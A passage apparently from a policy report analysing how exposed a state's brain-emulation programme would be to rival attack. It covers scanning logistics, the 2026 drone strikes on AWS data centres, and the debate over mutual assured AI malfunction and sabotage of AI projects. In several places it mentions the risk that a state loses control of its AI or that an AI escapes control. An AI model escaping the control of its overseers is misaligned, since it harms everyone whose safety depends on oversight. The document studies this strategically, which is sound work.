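A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, so a government could hide one almost anywhere. Once technicians have fixed it with chemicals, nobody has to keep the tissue alive, and the scan can take as long as it needs. But the government might not be able to replace the brain if an attack destroyed it. Scanning destroys the brain, so a programme that had chosen a particular physicist could not start again with the same person. Researchers also could not finish a half-completed scan with someone else's brain, because wiring differs between people. A programme that would accept any capable person could keep several preserved brains in different places.

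The microscopes are much harder to hide. Fast electron microscopes for this work cost between $500,000 and $10 million each, and only a handful of facilities have several. Asimov Press cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, that 20 electron microscopes would take about five years to image one mouse brain. A human brain is more than two thousand times larger. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that scanning one within a decade would take about 30,000 microscopes, and they compare the buildings that would house them to chip factories. At today's prices, the microscopes alone would cost $15 billion to $300 billion.

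If the tissue is swollen first, cheaper light microscopes can scan it. In a 2025 experiment described in the same report, Tavakoli and colleagues used a standard light microscope to image about 0.001 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in six and a half hours. At that speed, one human brain would take nearly 900,000 microscope-years. The LessWrong estimate of 16,000 microscopes for a one-year scan therefore depends on machines more than fifty times faster. Laboratories everywhere use light microscopes, so a buyer would attract less attention. But nobody yet sells the faster machines by the thousand, so a leader that lost a hall full of them might wait years for replacements.

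X-rays are a third possibility. Teams at about ten synchrotrons, large particle accelerators that produce intense X-ray beams, are cooperating to map a whole human brain, though too coarsely to show synapses. Some researchers have proposed swelling the tissue before X-raying it to get the missing detail. A programme that relied on synchrotrons would be the easiest to find, because their locations are public, and probably the slowest to rebuild.

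### From images to a wiring diagram

The raw images of one human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), at least an eighth of all the digital storage estimated to exist in 2025. Researchers have compressed such images 128-fold without making the neurons harder to trace. That would reduce the total to about 20 exabytes, which would fit on a million 20-terabyte hard drives.

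Before compression, a one-year scan would produce about 600 terabits of data per second. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect the data to be processed in a data centre beside the microscopes. The images, the machines and the unscanned tissue might then all be on one site, and a single attack could destroy everything the leader would need to finish.

The leader could avoid this, at some expense, by storing a second copy of the images in another city while the scan continued. Compression would cut the flow to about five terabits per second, which a modern fibre-optic cable can carry.

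Next, software has to trace each neuron through the images and find its connections. In the human cubic millimetre, experts spent more than three and a half hours per neuron correcting the software's tracing. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take about 150 million working years. A recent AI system reportedly makes the checking 84 times faster, but that would still leave nearly two million working years. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts that computers will take over this work, leaving physical scanning to limit the pace. If so, an attack on the tracing stage would do the leader little harm, provided the images survived, because the software could run again on other machines.

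The finished wiring diagram is far smaller than the images. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts it at roughly 2 petabytes, or about 20 bytes for each of 100 trillion synapses. It would fit on a hundred ordinary hard drives. Sending the diagram abroad over a line carrying 100 gigabits per second would take about two days, while sending the compressed images would take about fifty years.

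But the leader may not be able to rely on the diagram alone. Nobody knows yet which details of a brain an emulation needs, so Zanichelli and colleagues think early projects will have to keep enough of the original data to show structures inside cells. If researchers later needed a detail the diagram left out, they would have to go back to the images. Until they know which details matter, the leader would have to protect a million hard drives instead of a hundred.

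### The cell models

Models of brain cells consist of equations and the measurements used to set their parameters. Researchers hope to study worms, fish and flies, where they can record activity across most of the nervous system, to learn the rules that govern these cells, and then apply those rules to human tissue. This work is spread across many ordinary laboratories and produces code and data, so an attacker has no obvious target to bomb.

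An emulation programme depends on a small number of experts, and some of the measurements it needs are scarce. Neuroscientists told Zanichelli and colleagues that they assume less than 5 per cent of existing brain recordings are public. A laboratory that kept the only copy of its recordings in one building could lose years of work in an attack. A military programme would probably keep copies elsewhere, so if its experts were killed, their successors would still have the files.

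A rival could stop the programme by destroying either the scan or the cell models. The scan is the more vulnerable of the two while it is under way.

### Copies of a scan and stores of uranium

If the leader kept a copy of its scan and models in each of ten hiding places, a rival could destroy nine and the leader would still have everything. Enriched uranium can't be copied, so if Iran had divided its ten bombs' worth equally among ten hiding places and its enemies had destroyed nine, it would have had only enough left for one bomb.

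Suppose the rival has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying any one copy, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of destroying all ten copies is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. With 30 copies, it falls to about 4 per cent. If the diagram is enough, the leader needs a hundred hard drives for each extra copy, whereas enriching each extra kilogram of uranium takes time on centrifuges.

The rival would also struggle to know whether its attack had succeeded. Inspectors had weighed Iran's uranium before the bombing, so the world knew how much was missing afterwards. But nobody outside an emulation programme would know how many copies of a scan had existed before the attack.

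Fear of theft might lead the leader to keep fewer copies, because each one gives spies another chance to steal it. Encryption would solve much of this. The leader could store encrypted copies in many places and guard the key, which would be short enough to write on a card.

### When an attack would cause the most delay

Suppose a scan takes L years and the leader needs B years to replace the microscopes. A rival attacks t years into the scan and destroys the machines, the tissue and the images. The leader rebuilds and starts again with another brain, finishing at t + B + L instead of L. The attack has delayed the scan by

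t + B

years. If rebuilding takes two years and scanning takes one, an attack on the first day costs the leader two years and an attack on the last day costs it three. Once the scan is complete and the leader has copied it elsewhere, the same attack delays the emulation by nothing.

The rival therefore gains most by attacking just before the scan ends, but loses its chance if it waits slightly too long. If the leader had sent the images and the unscanned tissue to other sites, the leader would only have to finish the remaining work, and an attack at any time would delay it by B years.

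The earlier bargaining example gives a rough idea of when such delays would justify an open attack. There the rival stood to lose half of the stake, worth 5 in total, and counted each later year at 0.9 times the one before. If power shifts when the scan is finished, the attack is worth

5 × (0.9^(L − t) − 0.9^(L + B))

to the rival. With a ten-year scan and two years to rebuild, this exceeds the attack's cost of 2 only in about the last three and a half years of the scan. With a one-year scan it never exceeds 1.4, so the rival would not attack openly at all. It never exceeds 0.95 if the leader has stored its images and tissue elsewhere.

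The numbers are invented, but they show that a rival would have much more reason to attack a slow scan on one site than a fast scan or one with good backups. A leader could make an open attack less worthwhile, without threatening anyone, by keeping its data and tissue at several sites. Sabotage that put the microscopes out of action for two years would still be worthwhile at any point in a one-year scan, even against a leader with backups, if the rival lost only 0.5 by it.

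All of this assumes that the scan is the last thing the leader needs. If the cell models were still ten years away, an attack that set the scan back three years would not delay the first emulation, because the leader could scan again in the meantime. A leader might therefore scan early, store the images and finish the models later, in which case an attack on the microscopes might never be worthwhile.

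### What outsiders could detect

A rival would probably notice a project that bought thousands of microscopes. Buying a million hard drives would be less conspicuous, because large cloud companies already store several exabytes at a single site.

The rival could not tell from these signs what the microscopes were scanning. A hall that had spent years scanning mouse brains for medical research could switch to a human brain without any change visible from outside, so the rival would not see that the leader had begun the scan that mattered.

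The end of the scan would be just as hard to see. The leader would send out the last copies of the data over ordinary lines, and the microscopes might start on a second brain the next morning. A rival watching by satellite would see the hall still running and might conclude that it still had time to attack. By the calculation above, an attack at that point would destroy expensive equipment and kill people without delaying the programme.

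The leader could also scan more slowly to make the programme easier to hide. The LessWrong estimate amounts to 16,000 microscope-years, so 1,600 microscopes could do the scan in ten years, with 160 in each of ten medical institutes. The scan would be exposed for longer, but a raid on one institute would stop only a tenth of the work. Losing one institute's tissue could still leave a gap in the scan. Researchers are trying to mark each neuron with its own molecular label, which would let software match the pieces on either side of a gap. If that works, a partial loss would be much less serious.

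Scanning may be far easier than most estimates suggest. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) summarises a talk by Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome, who thought a scan showing every synapse could take less than a year and cost under $100 million. This is a minority view, and it would require the cost of imaging each cubic millimetre to fall to at most about a five-thousandth of the Wellcome Trust's mouse estimate. If he is right, the whole scan could be done in an unremarkable building in less time than American officials spent debating whether to bomb China's nuclear plants.

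Analysts disagree about how well states can watch one another's AI projects. With brain scanning, outsiders would have a large site to look for only if the leading state hurried and put its microscopes in one place.

### Data centres as the remaining target

Once copies of the scan and models were safe, a rival could still attack the computers that run them. How much computing an emulation will need is very uncertain. Zanichelli and colleagues cite older estimates of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ calculations per second. They also describe a simplified simulation of 86 billion neurons by Lu and colleagues, which used about 14,000 graphics chips and ran at least 65 times slower than a real brain.

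An emulation running at human speed would need about 20,000 H100 chips, according to the LessWrong estimate, and so roughly 28 megawatts if each chip takes 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the cooling. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* puts the cost of AI data centres at at least $50 billion per gigawatt, or about $1.4 billion for each copy. AI data centres are also much larger than ordinary ones and so easier to target, according to the article.

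Until 2026, nobody had much evidence of what a military attack would do to a large commercial data centre. On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel began their second war against Iran, Iranian drones struck data centres owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing company. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called it the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

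Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, wrote that drones or missiles struck three data centres, though AWS said that drones directly hit two in the United Arab Emirates and a nearby strike damaged one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from firefighting damaged them further. Two of AWS's three "availability zones" (groups of data centres) in the Emirates went offline. According to Free Press Journal's *Iran hits Amazon Web Services building in Bahrain*, more than 109 services failed or worked badly. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility, saying that the sites supported American military and intelligence networks.

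As the attacks continued, a second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole region offline. Cruise missiles later hit the Bahrain site, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. The claim that they "destroyed" it comes from Iranian state media.

During a truce, AWS expected repairs to take several months, as Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reported. But on 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three zones in the Emirates. It was still working on the other two zones and said it would next report on Bahrain in early 2027. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities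 left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

AWS had designed its zones so that one could fail while the others kept running. This protection failed because the strikes damaged several sites at once (Christian 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). Ten copies of a brain scan in one metropolitan area would give the leader much less protection than the earlier calculation suggests, because one campaign could reach all of them. A copy on another continent would probably have survived the strikes in the Gulf, as AWS customers' backups did.

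The strikes also show that even a modest attack can keep a data centre out of use for a long time. If the leader ran its emulations at one or two sites, a similar attack might stop them for six months or more. But the American and Chinese interiors are far harder to reach than the Gulf data centres, which stood within 200 miles of Iran. Iran also sent more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the Emirates alone, and it was already at war when it attacked. Emirati officials have since suggested building data centres underground with drone defences beside them, and the leader could do the same.

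The leader cannot copy chips, or uranium, as it can copy scans. If a rival destroyed half of the chips available for emulations, only half as many emulations could run until the leader found or bought replacements. But the leader could take over chips from its AI companies, as Shulman expected a government to do, and a rival would then have to attack most of the country's large data centres to keep the emulations from running. That would be a war against one of the leader's most valuable industries, and it would invite retaliation.

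## The proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction and its critics

A rival that could not risk bombing the leader's data centres might still gain something by threatening to. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) built a national strategy around such threats in their paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They predict that states will deter one another from racing to build superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Much of their reasoning would also apply to any other technology that let one state copy researchers.

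### What Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect

If only one state had superhuman AI scientists, it could develop new weapons faster than others could counter them, and it might find a way to disable their nuclear missiles. Its rivals would have to trust it not to use that power. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that American promises would not reassure Russia, which is an example of the commitment problem. The state might also lose control of its AI, which could endanger everyone, including its allies. Because either outcome would threaten a rival's survival, Hendrycks and his co-writers expect the rival to act before the project succeeds.

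They most fear a stage of AI development they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. A country could then turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. Shulman described the same feedback for emulated researchers.

Rivals could respond with an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe steps. The lowest step is espionage, followed by covert sabotage of an AI's training, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting low gives the leading state a chance to back down and shows it that the rival is serious.

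According to the TIME article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, MAIM will become the default as governments recognize the danger. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think it would still need maintenance to stay stable. They want governments to spell out the steps of the escalation ladder and say which projects would trigger them. They also want companies to build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill few people, and states to find ways of telling a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs a chatbot. Inspections would later supplement spying. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that others see it as escalation.

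This mixes a prediction with a recommendation, as Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Rivals might sabotage AI projects whether or not anyone approves, and a government might encourage mutual vulnerability even if it doubted that rivals would exploit it. The prediction is relevant to whether rivals would attack an emulation programme, while the recommendation concerns whether the threat of attack makes the world more stable.

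### Sabotage first, retaliation never

The name mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. In the nuclear case states threaten to retaliate for an attack, but under MAIM they threaten any rival that comes too close to superintelligence, even if it has attacked no one.

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, thinks MAIM reverses the nuclear model. His *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the Cold War was stable because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM makes striking first a policy. Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work, including a clear trigger, visible missiles, a known attacker and a retaliatory force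 likely to survive. They find that AI sabotage lacks or may lack each of them.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and say it answers some of the objections. They argue that sabotage does not depend on surviving an attack, because nobody has attacked yet. It also doesn't matter much if the leader never learns who sabotaged it, since the risk of losing the project can deter the leader anyway. They describe MAIM as preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but under the definitions used in this report it would nearly always be prevention.

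The Iranian comparison has aged badly, since they made it five months before the second and far larger war.

Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, want it to hold for only some years, until states can check one another's AI projects, whereas nuclear deterrence has had to last for most of a century.

### When a threat would stop the leader

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how strong the threat has to be. Suppose success is worth V to the leader, effective sabotage costs it L, and stopping leaves it with neither gain nor loss. If s is the chance of effective sabotage, going ahead is worth (1 − s)V − sL. The leader stops when that is zero or less, which happens when

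s ≥ V/(V + L)

If V is 10, the chance of effective sabotage has to be at least 0.83 when L is 2 and at least 0.5 when L is 10.

For sabotage to work, the rival has to notice the project in time, be willing to act, and succeed. If the chances of these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the combined chance is about 0.50, even though each is fairly high. That is barely enough to deter a leader that would lose 10, and not enough to deter one that would lose 2. Deterring the second leader would take a combined chance of 0.83, which requires about 0.94 at each step.

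Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected to the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published the same month. They argued that a leader loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival wreck it, because the programme is gone in both cases. In the formula, L is only the leader's loss from sabotage beyond the lost prize. If L is close to zero, the leader will go ahead unless sabotage is almost certain.

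The formula also assumes that sabotage ends the project for good. If it only delays success by k years, and each later year counts for 0.9 times the one before, the sabotaged leader still collects 0.9ᵏ × V. The condition becomes

s ≥ V / (V(1 − 0.9ᵏ) + L)

With L at 10, a two-year delay raises the required chance from 0.5 to 0.84. With L at 2, the right-hand side is more than 1, so even certain sabotage would not deter the leader unless the delay reached about 16 years. The result changes if the rival can catch up during the delay, because the leader then loses the prize as well as time. Threats of delay are therefore much stronger from a state close behind than from one far behind.

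Stopping may also leave the leader worse off, by some amount D, if it expects its rival to carry on and win. The required chance then rises to (V + D)/(V + L), which is 0.75 when V and L are 10 and D is 5. The condition is easier to meet if both sides stop, which is why MAIM has to be mutual.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to the RAND objection by arguing that threats are useful even against a leader that will not stop. Threats may lead it to choose less alarming research, or to spend money on protection that it would otherwise have spent on speed. If it ignores every warning, its rivals at least learn what it intends. But rivals that no longer doubt the leader's intentions have one less reason to hold back.

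### What a rival can see

David Abecassis set out seven conditions for deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The first three concern the red line, the stated limit that triggers a response. The leader must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the line, the rival must be able to monitor the line, and both must know where it is. The leader must also believe that the rival can carry out its threat and that it would. The leader's losses from the response must outweigh its gains, and the leader must be the kind of government that weighs such losses.

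Abecassis thinks MAIM's first problem is its red line. Hendrycks had given the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. Abecassis argues that a rival who sees this may have almost no time left to react. The leader can also get there in small steps, none of which seems worth a war, since AI already helps researchers and will help them a little more each year. An earlier line is hard to draw because a model that gets better at ordinary programming probably gets better at AI research too.

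Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no country seems willing to test the threat. The comparison is imperfect, because no government needs to attack a foreign power grid in its normal business, while the United States and China both want to do AI research every day. That makes it harder for them to stay well clear of a vague line.

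The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold concentrates on monitoring. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) he gives four reasons why states would misjudge one another:

- Chips and data centres are the easiest things to count, but progress also depends on algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a strong model that needed far less hardware than its American competitors.
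- A breakthrough could come faster than spies could report it.
- Dozens of laboratories, some with several sites, are hard to watch at once.
- Spying to measure a project looks much like spying to steal it, and could itself start a crisis.

The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also lists the difficulty of seeing a threshold as one of the first limits of the nuclear analogy.

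Arnold worries that a government might mistake a stockpile of chips for a bid for dominance when its rival is only building a national cloud service, or might miss a new design that puts its rival too far ahead to catch. False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose that in any year the chance of a dangerous project is 2 per cent, that the rival's intelligence service spots such a project 90 per cent of the time, and that it raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other years. About 27 per cent of its alarms would then be real, so a government that responded to every alarm with sabotage would mostly hit harmless projects. These numbers are made up, but even a good detector of a rare event has this problem.

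Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They argue that inspections and a known escalation ladder would make mistakes less likely. This fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not show that these measures would be in place in time. MIRI's essay also points out that the plan is circular. A rival is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to get inspectors in, but the threat depends on a red line that the rival cannot monitor until the inspectors are there. Abecassis sees one way out, which is to threaten things other than the AI project, but he notes that states resist such blackmail.

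He himself prefers a much earlier line, drawn at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of large numbers of them. Rivals could watch for that, though the world would lose other benefits of AI.

### Whether sabotage would work, and whether anyone would order it

Wildeford and Delaney doubt both. The leader can rebuild a damaged data centre or move the work elsewhere, while the saboteur risks retaliation out of proportion to what the attack achieves. The United States' 2018 nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. If so, the American government can guess this, and the threat of sabotage does little to deter it.

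Abecassis adds that developers watch an AI's performance closely during training and can return to the last good version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet probably reached only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have damaged. He distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes the forbidden project likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes its owner suffer even if it succeeds. Sabotage alone probably does too little to make the project fail. A rival that wanted a stronger threat would have to add punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and punishment is more likely to escalate.

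Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr likewise argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland in an open attack without using nuclear weapons.

The defence rests on how AI is built today. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of chips, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough that a powerful state could block them for months or years. The leader could fix these weaknesses, but that would take time and money it would rather put into the race. Delaney takes this argument seriously in a later review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, noting that protecting everything might take so long that China would catch up, and that even a false claim to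 have tampered with a model might stop the American government from trusting it with military work.

In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM says that stealing a model is arguably a kind of sabotage, since it also narrows the gap between the two states. Theft is less provocative than a fire and leaves the thief better off.

The two sides are partly talking about different rivals. China is close behind in AI and could probably make a credible threat of low-level sabotage, but Russia, with its weak AI industry, could not. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a state in Russia's position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leader or stealing its models.

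The leading state may also not learn what a rival will tolerate until it is attacked. Delaney notes that kinetic strikes on another country's civilian AI projects are far outside current norms, while cyberattacks are already common. So the first sabotage would probably be digital and deniable, and a government that has watched China issue many "final warnings" without acting on them might not recognize it as the start of an escalation.

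### Escalation

Critics at RAND fear that the arrangement would make war more likely. Each side would watch the other's laboratories with near-paranoid attention for a moment of danger that nobody can define, and Mazarr repeats the earlier commentary's warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He also doubts the proposal's premise, because he expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, with no single moment at which one country could dominate the rest.

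Rehman and colleagues also call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja think this reverses aggressor and victim, because the state bidding for total power is doing the coercing. The labels matter because they affect who gets help after an attack. A government whose data centre is sabotaged will call itself the victim, but its allies will be less likely to agree if they already believed the project threatened them too.

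The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum take a middle position in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They oppose any race, and they consider deterrence worth further study because it might delay the most advanced systems and give people time to make AI safer. They do not think deterrence could last long, since chips and algorithms keep improving everywhere, and eventually passing today's frontier will not require a giant data centre.

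Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that a mild form of deterrence could become a dangerous one. If laboratories became very good at stopping hackers and saboteurs, perhaps with AI's help, the only threat left would be missiles. A government might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed that the most advanced training was going on inside. This kind of deterrence also works only if all the important governments already believe in it, and one that did not would cross the threshold for attack without meaning to. Since a race without deterrence also risks nuclear escalation, they decline to say which is worse.

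Nobody in this debate has good evidence on that comparison. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a race would produce some of these dangers anyway, because preventive attacks occur in the bargaining models even without a doctrine. But officials who have adopted a doctrine, drawn up an escalation ladder, built the tools for each step and told the other side about it will find it harder to do nothing when an ambiguous report comes in.

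### Hiding, dispersing and hurrying

A leader that believes the threat can try to make sabotage less likely to succeed instead of stopping the project. In the example with V and L both at 10, a 0.50 chance of effective sabotage is just enough to make the project not worth starting. If the leader hides the project well enough to cut the rival's chance of noticing from 0.9 to 0.6, the chance of effective sabotage falls to 0.34 and the project is worth about 3.3. The leader will therefore hide it if secrecy reduces the project's value by less than that. Dispersing the project lowers the attack's chance of success. If that drops from 0.7 to 0.4 while the chance of noticing stays at 0.9, the chance of effective sabotage falls to 0.29 and the project is worth about 4.2.

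Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative for the United States, which could promise massive retaliation, protect its AI projects and deliberately make it hard for an enemy to judge how advanced they are or where to strike. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than a badly coordinated version of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Delaney writes that people who prefer MAIM should want remote data centres and should not want the highest level of computer security, because rivals need to be able to monitor the projects. People who would rather the United States raced ahead should want protected data centres and training spread over many sites.

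Mazarr also recommends hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, but for the sake of stability. If neither side can disable the other's AI, neither gains by trying. Hendrycks and Khoja regard the same measures as a sign of hostile intent. Cold War experience doesn't resolve this disagreement, because hidden submarines were stabilising only insofar as they protected a country's ability to retaliate. A hidden AI project might protect a lagging country from attack, or it might protect a bid to dominate everyone, and the two would look alike from outside.

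The third way for a leader to escape MAIM is to move fast. A leader that reaches superintelligence before its rivals act can presumably stop them from acting, so the RAND critics conclude that a successful sprint would nullify MAIM. A longer project also gives a rival more chances to sabotage it. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that a rival is willing to act, however long the project lasts, and that a willing rival has a 0.63 chance each year of noticing the project and sabotaging it successfully. The chance of effective sabotage is then 0.76 over three years and 0.50 over one. A leader that can do three years' work in one therefore has a good reason to do so, even if that means cutting corners.

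Knowing this, the rival may attack earlier, on weaker evidence. Arnold, writing for AI Frontiers, argues that each side then wants to attack first, because it fears being attacked if it seems close to success.

The leader bears some of the burden too. Secrecy keeps a project's scientists from talking to colleagues elsewhere, and scattered data centres are slower than one big one. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on these disadvantages to slow the leader down. Nobody has measured whether they slow it more than fear speeds it up.

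### The same conditions with emulation

None of these writers discusses brain emulation, so applying their conditions to it is an inference. Some of the conditions fit brain emulation better than they fit AI.

Nobody can emulate a particular human brain without scanning it. Diplomats could therefore draw a red line at any scan of a whole human brain that shows every synapse, and the leading state could not reach its goal without crossing it. That state could still approach the line in small steps, scanning mouse brains, then monkey brains, then a tenth of a human brain. But the last step would be a definite act, and AI research has no equivalent.

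A red line at brain scanning has two weaknesses. A scan alone would give the leader no military power and would have strong medical justifications, so the rival would be forbidding something that most people would consider harmless or admirable. The leader might also scan a brain years before the cell models worked, when no rival cared. A line at the first working human emulation would have the fault Abecassis found in the line at automated research, because the leader would cross it inside a data centre, leaving rivals very little time to respond.

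**Monitoring.** A hurried scan in one hall would be at least as conspicuous as a large data centre, but a slow scan spread over several institutes would attract little notice. The cell models, like new AI algorithms, would be invisible from outside. Arnold's first objection therefore applies fully once the scan is done, and his third applies as soon as the leader spreads out the work.

**Capability.** A rival could do serious damage by attacking a hurried scan at one site. In the earlier example, an attack on the last day of a one-year scan set the leader back three years. With V and L at 10, the delay condition requires a chance of effective sabotage of at least 0.79. To meet it, a rival with a 0.9 chance of noticing the scan and a 0.9 chance of destroying it would have to be almost certain to order the attack. With L at 2, even certain destruction of the scanning hall would not deter the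 leader, unless the three-year delay let the rival catch up.

After the scan, rivals mostly lose the ability to sabotage the project, because the leader can copy the data faster than anyone can destroy it. They could still attack its data centres or punish it. The same is partly true of AI, since a finished model is also a file that can be copied. But an AI developer needs a huge data centre to make its next model, whereas an emulation project needs one only to run what it already has.

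The most effective covert sabotage would look like an ordinary research failure, but a leading state that mistook it for one would receive no warning and have no reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence can work even if the state doesn't know who sabotaged it. But the state must still know that it was sabotaged. A rival would therefore have to choose between the most effective sabotage and the sabotage most likely to persuade the leading state to stop.

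**Will.** A government would find it hard to justify an attack on medical brain research, or on running emulations, to its own public.

The rival might also get less support from other states than it would against AI. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even the leader's allies to fear an AI that might escape control. Those allies would probably be less afraid of copies of a few well-known and trusted people, so the rival could be alone in opposing the leader. But emulations that can be trusted also make the leader's dominance more plausible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that an AI race would give any state a decisive strategic advantage, partly because the winner might not stay in control of its AI. A leader whose emulations stayed loyal, as Shulman imagined, would not have that problem, so the rival would have more reason to fear it.

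V, the leader's gain, is harder to estimate for emulation than for AI because it depends on what emulations cost to run. While they were expensive, the leader would have little to gain, and quite a weak threat might stop it. Once they were cheap, V would be very large, but by then the leader would probably have finished its scan and made its copies, which would weaken the threat.

The seventh condition, a government that weighs consequences, depends on who is in charge. A medical charity or private company might run the scan without knowing that a foreign ministry considered it a red line, and its own government might not have been told.

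MAIM's stabilising measures would also be hard to apply to emulation. A leader could build its scanning hall in a desert and promise to keep the only copy of the images there, so that a rival could always destroy them. Outsiders could not confirm the promise, because they would see no trace of a second copy being made. With AI, states can at least count the chips that an attack would have to target. Abecassis's proposed limit on large concentrations of chips might therefore work better for emulation than any rule about brains, since it would cap the number of emulations a state could run, however many copies of the file it held. The limit would become less effective as emulation software became more efficient.

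Brain emulation would also change how the leading state could avoid sabotage. With AI, a state can move quickly and secretly by starting recursive self-improvement in a data centre it already owns. A state scanning brains would have to choose between speed and secrecy, and if it feared sabotage it would probably choose secrecy. If the cell models were the last part to be finished, the final jump would be sudden in any case, and it would be harder for anyone to foresee if the threat of sabotage had pushed the leading state into secrecy years earlier.

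Even if the threat did stop the leader from scanning brains, chips would keep improving. Eckersley and Sandberg reasoned that emulation would be safer if it came while computers were still slow. If the cost of computing halves every three years, a state that paused for twelve years and then resumed could run sixteen times as many emulations for the same money when they first worked. The postponed shift in power would then be larger and more sudden, and by Powell's condition more likely to make a rival attack.

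## How likely analysts and exercises find a preventive attack in an AI race

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to attack a bid for superintelligence more or less by default. Burdette and Demelash come close to the opposite view, concluding in a May 2025 working paper that the probability of war over AGI is low in absolute terms. They also judged that a state would be more likely to start such a war to keep its own AGI monopoly than to stop another state from gaining one. Nobody has made a comparable assessment for brain emulation, so applying theirs to emulation is an inference.

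The paper later appeared as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, and its summary now compares preventive "attacks" instead of wars. The low probability still refers only to war, so it gives little assurance that rivals wouldn't use malware or set fire to a laboratory.

### What leaders would have to believe

Burdette and Demelash built a framework of variables and applied it to three scenarios in which the pressure to act early might turn into fighting. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the four variables:

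- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well a preventive attack would work
- what it would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including excessive demands the rival might make once it is stronger

The bargaining models already cover the first three but not the fourth. In those models, any state that grows stronger demands more, but real governments expect this only of some states. An emulation programme in an allied country might cause as little alarm as Britain's nuclear weapons caused in the United States.

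In this framework, leaders feel the most pressure to attack when they expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. In a passage Clark quotes, Burdette and Demelash write that leaders who "might roll the iron dice" would have to believe that the shift in power will be decisive and irreversible, and that it will leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to destroying them. They would also have to believe that force can prevent this without setting off a general war that would destroy them anyway.

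If a government had an even chance of holding each of these five beliefs, independently of the others, it would hold all five about 3 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent each, the figure would be 33 per cent. These percentages are invented, but they show why a low estimate is reasonable but sensitive to its assumptions. The beliefs are probably not independent, because an adviser who persuades a president that AGI will be decisive may well have already persuaded him that the lead will be permanent.

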